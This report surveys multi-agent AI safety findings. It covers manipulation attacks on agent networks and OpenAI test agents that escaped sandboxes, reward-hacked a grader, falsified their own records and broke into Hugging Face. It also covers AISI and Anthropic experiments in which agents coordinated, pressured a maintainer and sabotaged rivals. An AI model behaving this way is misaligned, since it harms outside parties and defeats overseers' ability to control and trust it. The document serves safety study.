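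The agents that complied had counted one source three times. Suppose an agent initially gives the audit a 10% chance of being real, and a message from an auditor is four times as likely if the audit is real as if it is fake. One message raises the probability to 31%. Three independent messages would multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, and raise the probability to 88%. If one person wrote all three, the extra messages add no evidence and the probability should stay at 31%. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) includes a simulation in which a method that treats reports from one source as independent quickly becomes less accurate as the number of reports grows. The simulation assumes that the reports are dependent, so it illustrates the error but does not measure how often real agents make it.

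The auditors' apparent authority may also have helped, though Microsoft Research did not vary it. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) did vary authority in *EAIR*, a set of simulated office workflows that Microsoft researchers helped to develop. They had someone falsely tell an agent that an outside vendor had caused an incident. Agents publicly blamed the vendor in 1.7% of runs when the claim came from an intern, and in 20% when it came from a vice-president with power over the agent. A further test of 48 runs suggested that power over the agent mattered more than the title, but the test was too small to be conclusive.

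### An unwitting intermediary

In the last attack, the target was an agent whose principal had entrusted it with details of a disability accommodation, a medical schedule, a preferred pharmacy and an emergency contact. The attacker wanted to get these details without contacting the target or its principal. They sent one direct message to a different agent, telling it that it was the target's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about the target's setup and report back.

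The intermediary introduced itself warmly, asked what the target's user hoped to do, and turned the short instruction it had received into a questionnaire. The target disclosed all four kinds of information over five messages, and the intermediary relayed it to the attacker.

Security specialists would call this "living off the land", in which an intruder uses legitimate tools already present so that the activity looks normal. It also resembles lateral movement, in which an intruder goes from one compromised machine to the next, although here nobody had to compromise a machine.

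The attack is hard to detect from any one agent's log. The target's log contains a friendly conversation with another agent and no trace of the attacker. The intermediary's log contains all the messages, but they look like a task completed as requested. It doesn't show that the attacker had no right to assign the role, or that the target's principal expected the details to stay private. An investigator would have to combine the two logs and know who was allowed to see what. With two intermediaries in a row, no agent's log would contain all the messages.

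Information can leak this way without an attacker. Ma and colleagues tested a workflow in which one agent relayed a person's questions to a specialist agent with access to restricted records. In 70 of 90 runs across ten models, restricted information reached someone who was not entitled to it. The specialist could have checked what the person was allowed to see, but never did. The relaying agent passed on 70 of the specialist's 73 disclosures, so having an extra agent between the person and the records offered almost no protection.

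### Warnings that spread

A few agents on Microsoft's platform began to defend themselves and others. One frequently posted warnings about suspicious content, although its system prompt contained only a general instruction to protect its principal's private data. After the attacks prompted a discussion on the forum, another agent wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post. Other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before, and new agents adopted the same norms before anyone had attacked them.

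The borrowed language is good evidence that the manifesto influenced other agents, but it is less clear how much the manifesto protected them. Microsoft Research does not report success rates from before and after the manifesto, and it had no comparison group of agents that had not read it. A large effect is plausible, since a one-paragraph warning gave almost complete protection in the mind-virus experiments.

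But the forum promotes whatever agents vote for, which is how both the manifesto and the smear became prominent. An attacker could write a popular post telling agents to report suspicious messages to a fake security account.

The defence also complicates testing. Agents on a live platform remember and discuss earlier attacks, so a repeated attack doesn't start from the same conditions. If it fails, a tester can't easily tell whether the agents were resistant from the start.

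### Safeguards

Microsoft Research proposes measures to slow the spread of information, check where it comes from and make it easier to trace. Microsoft Research did not test these measures against the four attacks, so the matches below between measures and attacks are predictions.

| Safeguard | How it works | What it would interrupt | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hop limit | The platform stops a message after a set number of forwards | The worm | A request that an agent rewrites in its own words |
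| Rate limits and added friction | Agents can send or promote only so much in a given time | The worm and the smear campaign | A single request to one intermediary |
| Quarantine | The operator isolates agents that seem to be spreading something harmful | The worm | Changes that agents have already saved |
| Independence checks | Agents or the platform check whether supporting accounts have different owners and evidence | The fake auditors and the invented evidence in the smear | Manipulated agents with different owners, if the check covers only ownership |
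| Cross-agent tracing | The platform records which agent sent what to whom, and what prompted it | The intermediary, and the hidden origin of the smear | Messages outside the platform |

A limit of two forwards would have stopped the worm at the third agent. To enforce it, however, the platform would need to recognise each message as a continuation of the previous one, which is difficult when agents paraphrase. The existing limits on actions ended the worm and contained its cost, but only after all six agents had disclosed their data.

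Quarantine has a similar weakness. In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that containing an attack does not repair the damage. The agent that had added the attacker's text to its system prompt would still have it after leaving quarantine, unless someone removed it.

An independence check must cover the evidence as well as the accounts. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined reviews in ERC-8004, a reputation system for AI agents that runs on public blockchains. On Base, one of these blockchains, it flagged 92.6% of the reviews that declared a proof of payment as Sybil activity, the same rate as for reviews with no evidence of any interaction. Asking for proof of payment made no difference because the system did not check that the payment had happened.

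Verified identities would help in some cases. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), which draws on a year of red teaming, recommends cryptographic proof of identity for agents in high-risk settings and warns against granting permissions based on a role an agent claims for itself. Proof of identity would expose a false auditor if the platform kept a list of real ones, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from registering three accounts and obtaining a valid identity for each.

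Tracing has some experimental support. Ma and colleagues gave an AI auditor 100 complete records of simulated workflows, and it found all 44 planted failures. It also reported problems in 33 of the other 56 records, which someone would have to check. Few real investigators have such complete records. Yang and colleagues also warn that a monitor that covers the whole network concentrates sensitive data in one place.

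Microsoft Research's list omits the best-tested remedy for the intermediary attack, which is to attach the original requester's permissions to every step of a delegated task. When Ma and colleagues did this, restricted information leaked in none of 20 runs and the agents still answered the request in all 20, though they tested only one model. The same control would have blocked the onboarding trick if the platform had a record that the attacker had no right to the medical details.

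Microsoft Research also wants people to have a reliable way to intervene, which approval requests alone may not provide. In the company's year of red teaming, bypassing human approval was the most consistently exploited failure. One method was to request approval so often that people stopped paying attention, and another was to split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless.

### What the study can and cannot establish

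All four attacks worked at least once on a live platform with basic protections, but the study does not show how common such failures are. Microsoft Research writes that "many" agents complied with the fake auditors and "a subset" resisted, but gives no numbers. It also does not report which attacks worked on which models, so the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agents may account for much of the success. Huang and colleagues write that GPT-5 also "struggled" in the network, but they give no rate either. The platform belonged to one company, and agents on an internal network have more reason to trust one another than agents that meet on the open internet.

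Microsoft Research also states that testing agents in isolation could not reproduce any of the four patterns. That is true of the whole patterns, but some parts of them can be tested on a single agent. A tester could send an agent the relay message and see whether it disclosed its principal's wallet data. They could also send the audit request from one account instead of three, or have the attacker ask the target directly for the medical details. If the target would have answered the attacker directly, the intermediary hid the attacker's identity but did not make the theft easier. The smear is the clearest network-level failure, because a pile-on requires a group.

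The study did not include these comparisons, and few others do. Yang and colleagues identified 21 evaluations where a test with a single agent could have shown whether interaction made a failure worse, but only six included one.

People also designed the four attacks by hand, which limits what the exercise could find. Huang and colleagues later had a language model generate about 30,000 negotiating strategies from 2,500 Wikipedia articles, many on unrelated subjects. Two copies of GPT-5.1 first traded coffee beans for 1,000 rounds without these strategies, and neither side ever took a loss. Some sellers did sell at a loss when buyers used the strategies. In one, the buyer cited an imaginary "Geneva Coffee Convention" that capped the price. The experiment suggests that a red team may overlook attacks that no person would fall for. Each trade involved only one buyer and one seller, so it does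 not show whether such absurd arguments would spread through a network.

### Later tests

Later studies have tested parts of the exercise under more controlled conditions. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tests a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In its larger simulations, a malicious text reached 60% to 80% of agents, in chains of up to eight hops, even though the agents exchanged only documents, not messages. The attack needed an outside service that put a clean copy of the text into each new document, so blocking unapproved outside connections would remove this route. The result suggests that agent worms can also spread among newer models.

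*WeClawArena* (Wang, Yuan et al., 2026) presents a benchmark in which agents with different owners work together on tasks such as booking travel, reviewing code and coordinating clinical cases. Each of its 124 tasks has one version without an attacker and four with different kinds of attack, for a total of 620 versions. The version without an attacker lets testers distinguish harm caused by an attack from ordinary failure, which Microsoft's case studies could not do systematically. Of the eight models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 resisted attacks best overall, but no model was the most resistant to every kind. Attacks that used false authority or tampered evidence caused harm more often than those that disrupted cooperation.

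The benchmark does not measure how much the other agents contribute to a failure, because both versions of a task involve several agents. Microsoft Research's later benchmark, *SocialReasoning-Bench*, tests how well an agent negotiates for its user but does not cover spread through a network.

Open registration remains largely untested. Yang and colleagues reviewed 44 security evaluations of multi-agent systems and found that 42 kept the same participants throughout. The other two let agents create new agents, but only under a single administrator. Microsoft's fake auditors joined the platform by registering new accounts, a step that tests with a fixed list of participants leave out.

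## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Each agent should have worked alone during the routine test, but they found one another, and about 700 of them ended up attacking the company. No attacker had sent them a malicious message, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack. In the OpenClaw and Microsoft studies, by contrast, the failures began with researchers who wanted to make agents fail.

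Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers the technical events and the company's response. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* covers what the agents did together and why. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

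### From a first message to an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent receives a piece of software and a flaw in it, and must use the flaw to retrieve hidden data called the flag. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

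OpenAI wanted to measure the most these models could do, so it had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It relied instead on sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. But the sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software packages, and agents could leave text there for other agents to find.

They had begun to do so two months earlier, during training. On 12 May an agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Within a day other agents were finding such notes and adding their own.

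| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet and shared what they learned | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the package service | Staff traced an alert to the message board but let the evaluation continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | A security team rebuilt the service, which erased the messages |
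| 8 July | Set up new message boards | Evaluations had resumed the day before |
| 10–13 July | Found Hugging Face credentials and broke in | No alert led OpenAI to the attack |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters | An alert on 19 July started an investigation, which linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day; OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on the June alert, which came two weeks before the attack. The responders had correctly worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the package service as a message board and as a route into the wider network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

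The team that handled the July outage found that someone had taken over the service. The team closed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the service, which removed the message board only as a side effect. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders of the response did not know about the board or what the communication between agents meant.

The rebuild also left the causes in place. The research model had gone through training in the weeks when agents could use the earlier board, and OpenAI believes that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. Erasing the messages did not change the model, so when the evaluation restarted, its agents did not need the old messages to start using such channels again.

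The main board of 8 July started when one agent asked for ideas about a task it had concluded was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them. Early the next morning the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private data, and a second agent repeated the method and shared it. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. That afternoon they began to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four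 private code repositories. The agents also defeated the isolation meant to contain them and falsified some of the records of their own actions.

The attack ended partly by chance. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR suspects that some outside process shut them down but does not know which. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. By the time OpenAI's own alert came, agents running on a different internal model had used material left behind by the earlier agents to regain administrator access to the package service. OpenAI has since paused some of its training and tightened its safeguards.

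### Why the agents joined in

Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Many of the unsolved tasks probably had no legitimate solution. ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30% to 40% of the target programs, an agent cannot reach the flag through the specified flaw. That is more than the 22% left unsolved, so either the estimate is too high or models had passed some tasks with no legitimate solution by other means.

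An agent with an impossible task could give up or look for a way to cheat. Getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend is called *reward hacking*. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent, and some of that training had also rewarded this kind of cheating. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it copied the original instead and received a high reward. During ExploitGym, agents that were allowed to reason more were more likely to end up on the message board.

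Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, which was enough to cheat because OpenAI's grader checked only the flag. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper, which led them to expect a second check on whether an agent had found the flag through the intended flaw. They spent days trying to satisfy or deceive this check, which OpenAI's grader did not make. Agents that had already seen the flag called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the grader to find this in their transcripts (the records of their reasoning and actions) and disqualify them.

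This misunderstanding also explains much of the attack. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. Most had several motives, but learning about the grader was the main one for about 60%. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions. The agents could already produce the flags, which fits METR's explanation better, but METR's researchers did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

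Training also helps explain why the agents worked together. OpenAI teaches its models to divide a task among several agents through an official collaboration tool. It believes agents generalised from this training and improvised their own channels when the tool was unavailable. OpenAI reviewed one of the research model's training runs and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data, had risen sharply.

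Once in contact, agents took on one another's goals. OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face but paused after noting that its task did not cover outside systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, although the second had no authority to give it. A message from another agent was enough, without the official-sounding names that Microsoft's fake auditors had. A different agent wrote in its reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

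Agents read the board because it was useful to them, so nobody had to design a worm, a message that made them pass it on. Forum posts had spread ideas poorly in the mind-virus experiments, but this board's readers mostly ran on the same model, faced the same obstacle and misunderstood the grader in the same way, so a post about getting past the obstacle was relevant to nearly all of them. That would explain why they joined so quickly, though nobody has tested this. In the terms used for financial systems, the impossible tasks and the misread paper acted as a common shock, and the message board added contagion.

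### What the group could do that one agent could not

On 9 July, a new agent introduced itself on the board. It had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger remaining compute budget. The founder sent the new agent its notes and let it take over the research, so the work could continue after the founder's budget ran out.

The newcomer became the most important early coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Some agents looked for security flaws, while others searched for credentials or maintained shared tools. They used words such as HOLD and VETO to keep others from interfering with a job in progress. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least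 19 began publishing keys for signing their messages cryptographically, so that readers could check who sent them.

A single agent with enough time might have done some of this work, but it could not have studied the grader in the same way, because an agent stops running when it submits its answer and never sees what the grader does with it. With the board, an agent about to submit could arrange for information about the grading to reach the others after it had stopped. Most of these attempts failed, but one revealed the beginning of the command that ran the grader. The agent that sent this information could not benefit from it, but later agents used it to plan further experiments.

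Other experiments put an agent's own run at risk. On 9 July one agent agreed to try to crash and reset its virtual computer. Its transcript ends right after the test, and other agents warned against repeating it. The coordinator later appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One volunteer promised to disable the software it was supposed to attack, which would almost certainly have made it fail its task, but then tried to delay. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, saying the result would save hundreds of others. The volunteer's reasoning suggests that it went ahead, but METR could not confirm this.

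METR describes this behaviour as altruism towards peers, and some agents called their own actions "altruistic". A less generous explanation for many cases is that volunteers often expected the grader to disqualify them anyway, so they mistakenly believed they had little to lose. This doesn't explain why so many agents shared useful discoveries with no clear benefit to their own task. METR noticed no agents that just took what they needed from the board and encouraged others to do the general work. The model's training in teamwork is a plausible reason, but METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

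METR judges that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached some of these results, even if it had run for a very long time, but METR did not test this with an experiment. By 13 July the group had not achieved its main aim, a general way to deceive the grader, and METR cannot say how much of the coordination was helpful or distracting. Agents also interfered with one another. Some ignored requests to pause, and one announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when nobody replied.

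### Agents that declined

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that saw what the others had gained access to and concluded, "clearly unethical. We won't." METR describes another that identified the uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and kept away. A few agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

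Some agents also refused certain actions but continued with others. One decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's servers but kept using stolen credentials. Another wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent first. A third agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, the manipulation of people to gain access, and the agent that proposed it dropped it. The email would have gone out through a system the agents had hacked, but neither agent treated that as a reason to stop the rest of their activity.

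Neither report gives the number of agents that declined. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined, so at most about 53 did not. Some of those may have been busy with something else.

No agent is known to have alerted a person. METR searched all its transcripts and found between three and six in which an agent considered doing so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others that they had nobody to tell, though none looked for a way to report. On Microsoft's platform, warnings on the forum changed how other agents behaved, but in the Hugging Face attack, most refusals removed one participant without stopping the attack. A clear way to report to a person might have helped, but only if at least one of the few agents that considered reporting had used it early.

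### How METR and Redwood Research investigated

The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A check showed that these covered only around 30% of the messages about the attack. OpenAI then supplied almost 1,200 more transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set, for a total of about 1,300. To test the larger set, the investigators drew 100 messages at random. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to an agent in the set. The record is therefore close to complete for the main board during the week of the attack.

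People could not read all the transcripts, since a single one often ran to millions of tokens. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis and wrote well over a thousand pages. The agents used about $400,000 in free credit from OpenAI, which did not otherwise pay for the work.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that carried out the attack. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had sent Hugging Face a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description, and the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed. An auditor that runs on the same model as the agents it audits may share their blind spots, which is a form of correlated failure.

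The counts of 70,000 messages and 1,200 agents that used the board are fairly secure, because simple text searches are enough to produce them. But the figure of 700 attackers and the findings about the agents' motives depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's classification of the transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsified entries METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

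OpenAI deactivated the research model after the incident, so the investigators could not query it or rerun the situation with one condition changed, such as removing the message board. They could see what its agents had done, but they were limited in what they could conclude about the causes.

METR's investigation was also narrow in scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period covered as 7 to 13 July. That period formally began on 26 June, but METR saw only one transcript from before the rebuild. The investigation did not cover the earlier message boards in training, the later break-in at OpenAI itself or the quality of OpenAI's response. Only OpenAI has therefore given an account of why staff let the evaluation continue in June, which is the decision an outside investigator would most want to examine.

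OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it limited direct quotations of the models' reasoning to 30. METR states that the report is missing nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the removals it mentions. It also admits it worried that the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, though it stands by its findings. Anthropic has agreed to wider terms for an investigation of incidents in which a misconfiguration let its own models reach the open internet during cybersecurity tests. METR will have an initial eight weeks, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and access to employees who may share confidential information.

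*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticises OpenAI's technical report for quoting almost none of the models' or staff's reasoning. OpenAI's shorter summary does quote the models, so the criticism is fairer about the staff. Neither document explains in any detail what the people who saw the warnings were thinking.

### Were the agents already cheating?

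The 1,200 agents on the board were not a random sample of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Most had found it because they were stuck and looking for a way to cheat. On this view, the board revealed existing bad behaviour, and the incident is a large collection of individual failures. Some evidence for this comes from a different training task, where on 13 May an agent that could not find a file tried an exposed Hugging Face credential, apparently without help from other agents.

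But breaking into another company is a much bigger step than cheating on a test, and most of the agents took it only after others had shown them how. Before the method for extracting private data appeared on the board, about a fifth of the agents there were involved in the attack. Soon afterwards, over 90% were. The large group that had already been on the board for hours joined at that rate too, so the rise did not come only from new arrivals. The selection effect explains why so many of these agents were willing to cheat, but not why hundreds of them turned to the same outside target on the same day.

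The board combined many separate attempts to cheat into one attack and gave each agent credentials and methods it would have been unlikely to find alone, but it probably did not make honest agents cheat. If that is right, both the cheating and the coordination need a remedy. Fixing impossible tasks and rewarding agents for stopping would reduce the number that try to cheat, and closing unintended channels would keep those that still try from working together.

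To separate the two effects, testers could give agents solvable or impossible tasks, with or without a place to leave messages, and compare how often agents in each of the four groups went beyond their task. All four groups would need the same budget and a properly sealed environment. Testers could also run a simpler test on a single agent by planting a message from a supposed peer and recording whether the agent acted on it. This would not show whether the agents' efforts build on one another, as they did here.

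The agents had unusually large budgets and few safeguards, so the rates from this incident should not be applied to OpenAI's products. In preliminary tests afterward, OpenAI found that models taking ExploitGym could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products.

### A similar case at the UK AI Security Institute

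Later the same month, separate runs also coordinated in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

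In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse accounts and files it had left there, and later agents found and used them.

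The causes overlap with those at OpenAI. The agents were persistent, the task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. However, agents also misbehaved in some runs that included the necessary instructions. The main difference is that AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so they did not have to escape from anything. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour.

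This coordination was much smaller, and AISI does not report that it made the attacks more harmful. It matters mainly because most of the actions came from another company's model. This makes it unlikely that agents leave messages for other agents, and act on the ones they find, only because of how OpenAI trained one research model. Public sites such as GitHub are also harder to close off than an internal package service, and a tester who resets only the test environment between runs would leave the messages on those sites in place.

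## Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents

The agents that broke into Hugging Face began working together while OpenAI was testing something else. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes experiments in which the company's Frontier Red Team deliberately put Claude agents in groups of three to 80, with no outside attacker. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were the oldest models tested, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 were newer, and Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 belonged to the most capable class.

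### What agents gain from working together

In one experiment, Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects, coordinate on a shared forum and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which reported flaws were real and new. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code.

With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. The group also used about four times as many tokens (27 million compared with 6.5 million), and roughly half of its flaws lay outside the core directories where the independent agents had to look. The group used about 100,000 tokens per flaw and the independent agents about 310,000. If only flaws in the core directories count, the group's figure rises to about 200,000, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on that basis.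 Much of the group's lead therefore came from a larger token budget and the freedom to choose where to search. The experiment didn't include independent agents with the same freedom, so it doesn't show how much the forum added.

The independent agents found 21 flaws, but the group also found 12 of these, so the independent search added only nine to the group's 266. Anthropic calls the methods complementary because they had only 12 flaws in common. The group kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, built its own tools, and some of its agents specialized. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses this result alongside the Hugging Face attack, in which agents became more capable by using exploits that others had posted on the message board.

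Agents searching for flaws can largely ignore one another's mistakes. To test agents on a task where they can't ignore them, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. All the games were bad. They ran at speeds people couldn't follow and had incomprehensible interfaces. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

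However, the models failed to cooperate in different ways. Groups of 80 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code when running Sonnet 4.6 and 980 when running Opus 4.6, but they merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both merged most of their changes and worked on files that other agents had written. A tester who counted only merged changes would have wrongly concluded that the Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents collaborated well.

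### Many copies, one decision

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents running the same model started at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch, a separate line of work on the code, named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked each agent in another group to make something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects then ran into similar failures.

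Unlike matching titles, matching decisions can do harm when agents share a resource. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Frequent requests help an agent if the others are patient, but when every agent makes them, they only add to the load. In a test with one agent, its jobs would probably have gone through quickly.

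The example is less conclusive about the cause, because people and agents with different models also overload shared systems, and Anthropic didn't compare identical agents with a mixed group. The ratio also doesn't show how much work was lost, because Anthropic doesn't say how many jobs the system could have accepted without the flood.

Anthropic suggests that a central forum where agents agree on common rules might help, though it acknowledges that this depends on the model and its instructions. Its other experiments give reason for doubt. The agents that built ray tracers and compilers could already communicate, and so could agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The agents in the prisoner's dilemma all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which reduced everyone's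 reward.

A forum can also create conformity of its own. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, which *Science Advances* published in a later version in 2026, gave agents a choice between two meaningless options. Each agent started with a random choice. The simulation then repeatedly picked one agent, showed it everyone's current choice and asked it to choose again. For nearly all of the ten models tested, the probability that an agent chose the first option closely followed a formula from the physics of magnets:

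*P*(*m*) = ½ × [tanh(*βm*) + 1]

Here *m* is the share of agents that favour the first option minus the share that favour the second, and *β* measures how strongly a model follows the majority. Suppose 60% favour the first option, so *m* is 0.2. If *β* is 0, the next agent chooses at random. If *β* is 1, it picks the first option about 60% of the time, which roughly preserves the split. If *β* is 3.75, it picks the first option 82% of the time, so a small majority that arose by chance soon grows.

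For a whole group to agree quickly, *β* has to exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size. Since *β* also tends to fall as groups grow, De Marzo and colleagues estimated the largest group in which each model's agents could agree quickly. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, *β* was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried. They put the limit for informal human groups at around 200.

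These results, from other companies' models, support Anthropic's finding of conformity, although the models date from 2023 and 2024 and the choice had no consequences. They also show a second way conformity can arise. Thirty agents that start together can choose the same branch name without seeing one another's choices because they share a model, whereas De Marzo's agents started out divided and converged because they could see what the others had chosen. A forum could stop agents from flooding a queue and still spread a bad decision that gained an early lead by chance. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release about the study, mentions follow-up work in which groups agreed completely on a wrong decision.

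Testing a single agent may not reveal a group's biases. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) reports that agents without central direction developed conventions that the whole population adopted. Strong collective biases could emerge during this process even when the agents showed no bias individually.

### Whom to believe

A forum is only useful if agents can judge what they read there. In one of Anthropic's tests, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not observe, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on reports from four scripted peers, each covering part of that world. One peer lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable. Because the reports overlapped, the lies eventually contradicted honest peers' reports.

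As the liar lied more often, the accuracy of the Sonnet models' route decisions fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Newer models generally scored closer to an ideal agent that worked out who was lying. The test was fairly easy because the liar worked alone. Microsoft's three fake auditors confirmed one another's story, and an agent that looks only for contradictions could trust such a group more than a lone honest source.

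The opposite danger is that a group ignores one member who is right. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong choice and the decisive facts are known only to individual members. Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four agents, which discussed two options in areas such as hiring or property investment and then voted. Each model completed 400 tasks.

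A majority chose the better option about 85% of the time in groups running Mythos 5, but only 17% to 36% of the time in groups running other models, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups had the information and ability they needed but failed to pool what their members knew. Human groups make the same mistake, either because members don't mention what only they know or because they give in once a consensus forms.

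Anthropic warns that making agents more sceptical in general would help with liars but make them more likely to dismiss a lone dissenter. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, however, so a model can improve at one without getting worse at the other. Improving at both requires better judgement about which source to believe. No test combined the two problems by putting a liar in a group where another member held the decisive fact.

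### Three agents with incompatible orders

In the previous experiments, agents that shared a task had the same goal. Anthropic also tested what happens when agents have different goals, after seeing similar behaviour in real use. It gave three copies of a model control of the same server and told each to rewrite the program on it in a different programming language. No copy was told that the others existed. Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

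Every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, and the agents began to sabotage one another. They shut down rivals' programs, locked rivals out of the server and disguised their own work, though their instructions called for none of this. One Mythos Preview agent considered removing the others' access. It noted that this could harm "real colleagues", but weighed that against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable.

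Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or the conflict remained unresolved. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, or about 118 of 120. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unresolved. In many successful runs, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting orders rather than hostile intentions. They then apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to decide.

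The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was, because Anthropic also counted runs as truces when one agent won by force and then reversed what it had done. An outside system that depended on the program could have been disrupted in the meantime. More capable models could also lock out their rivals faster, so an operator would have less time to step in.

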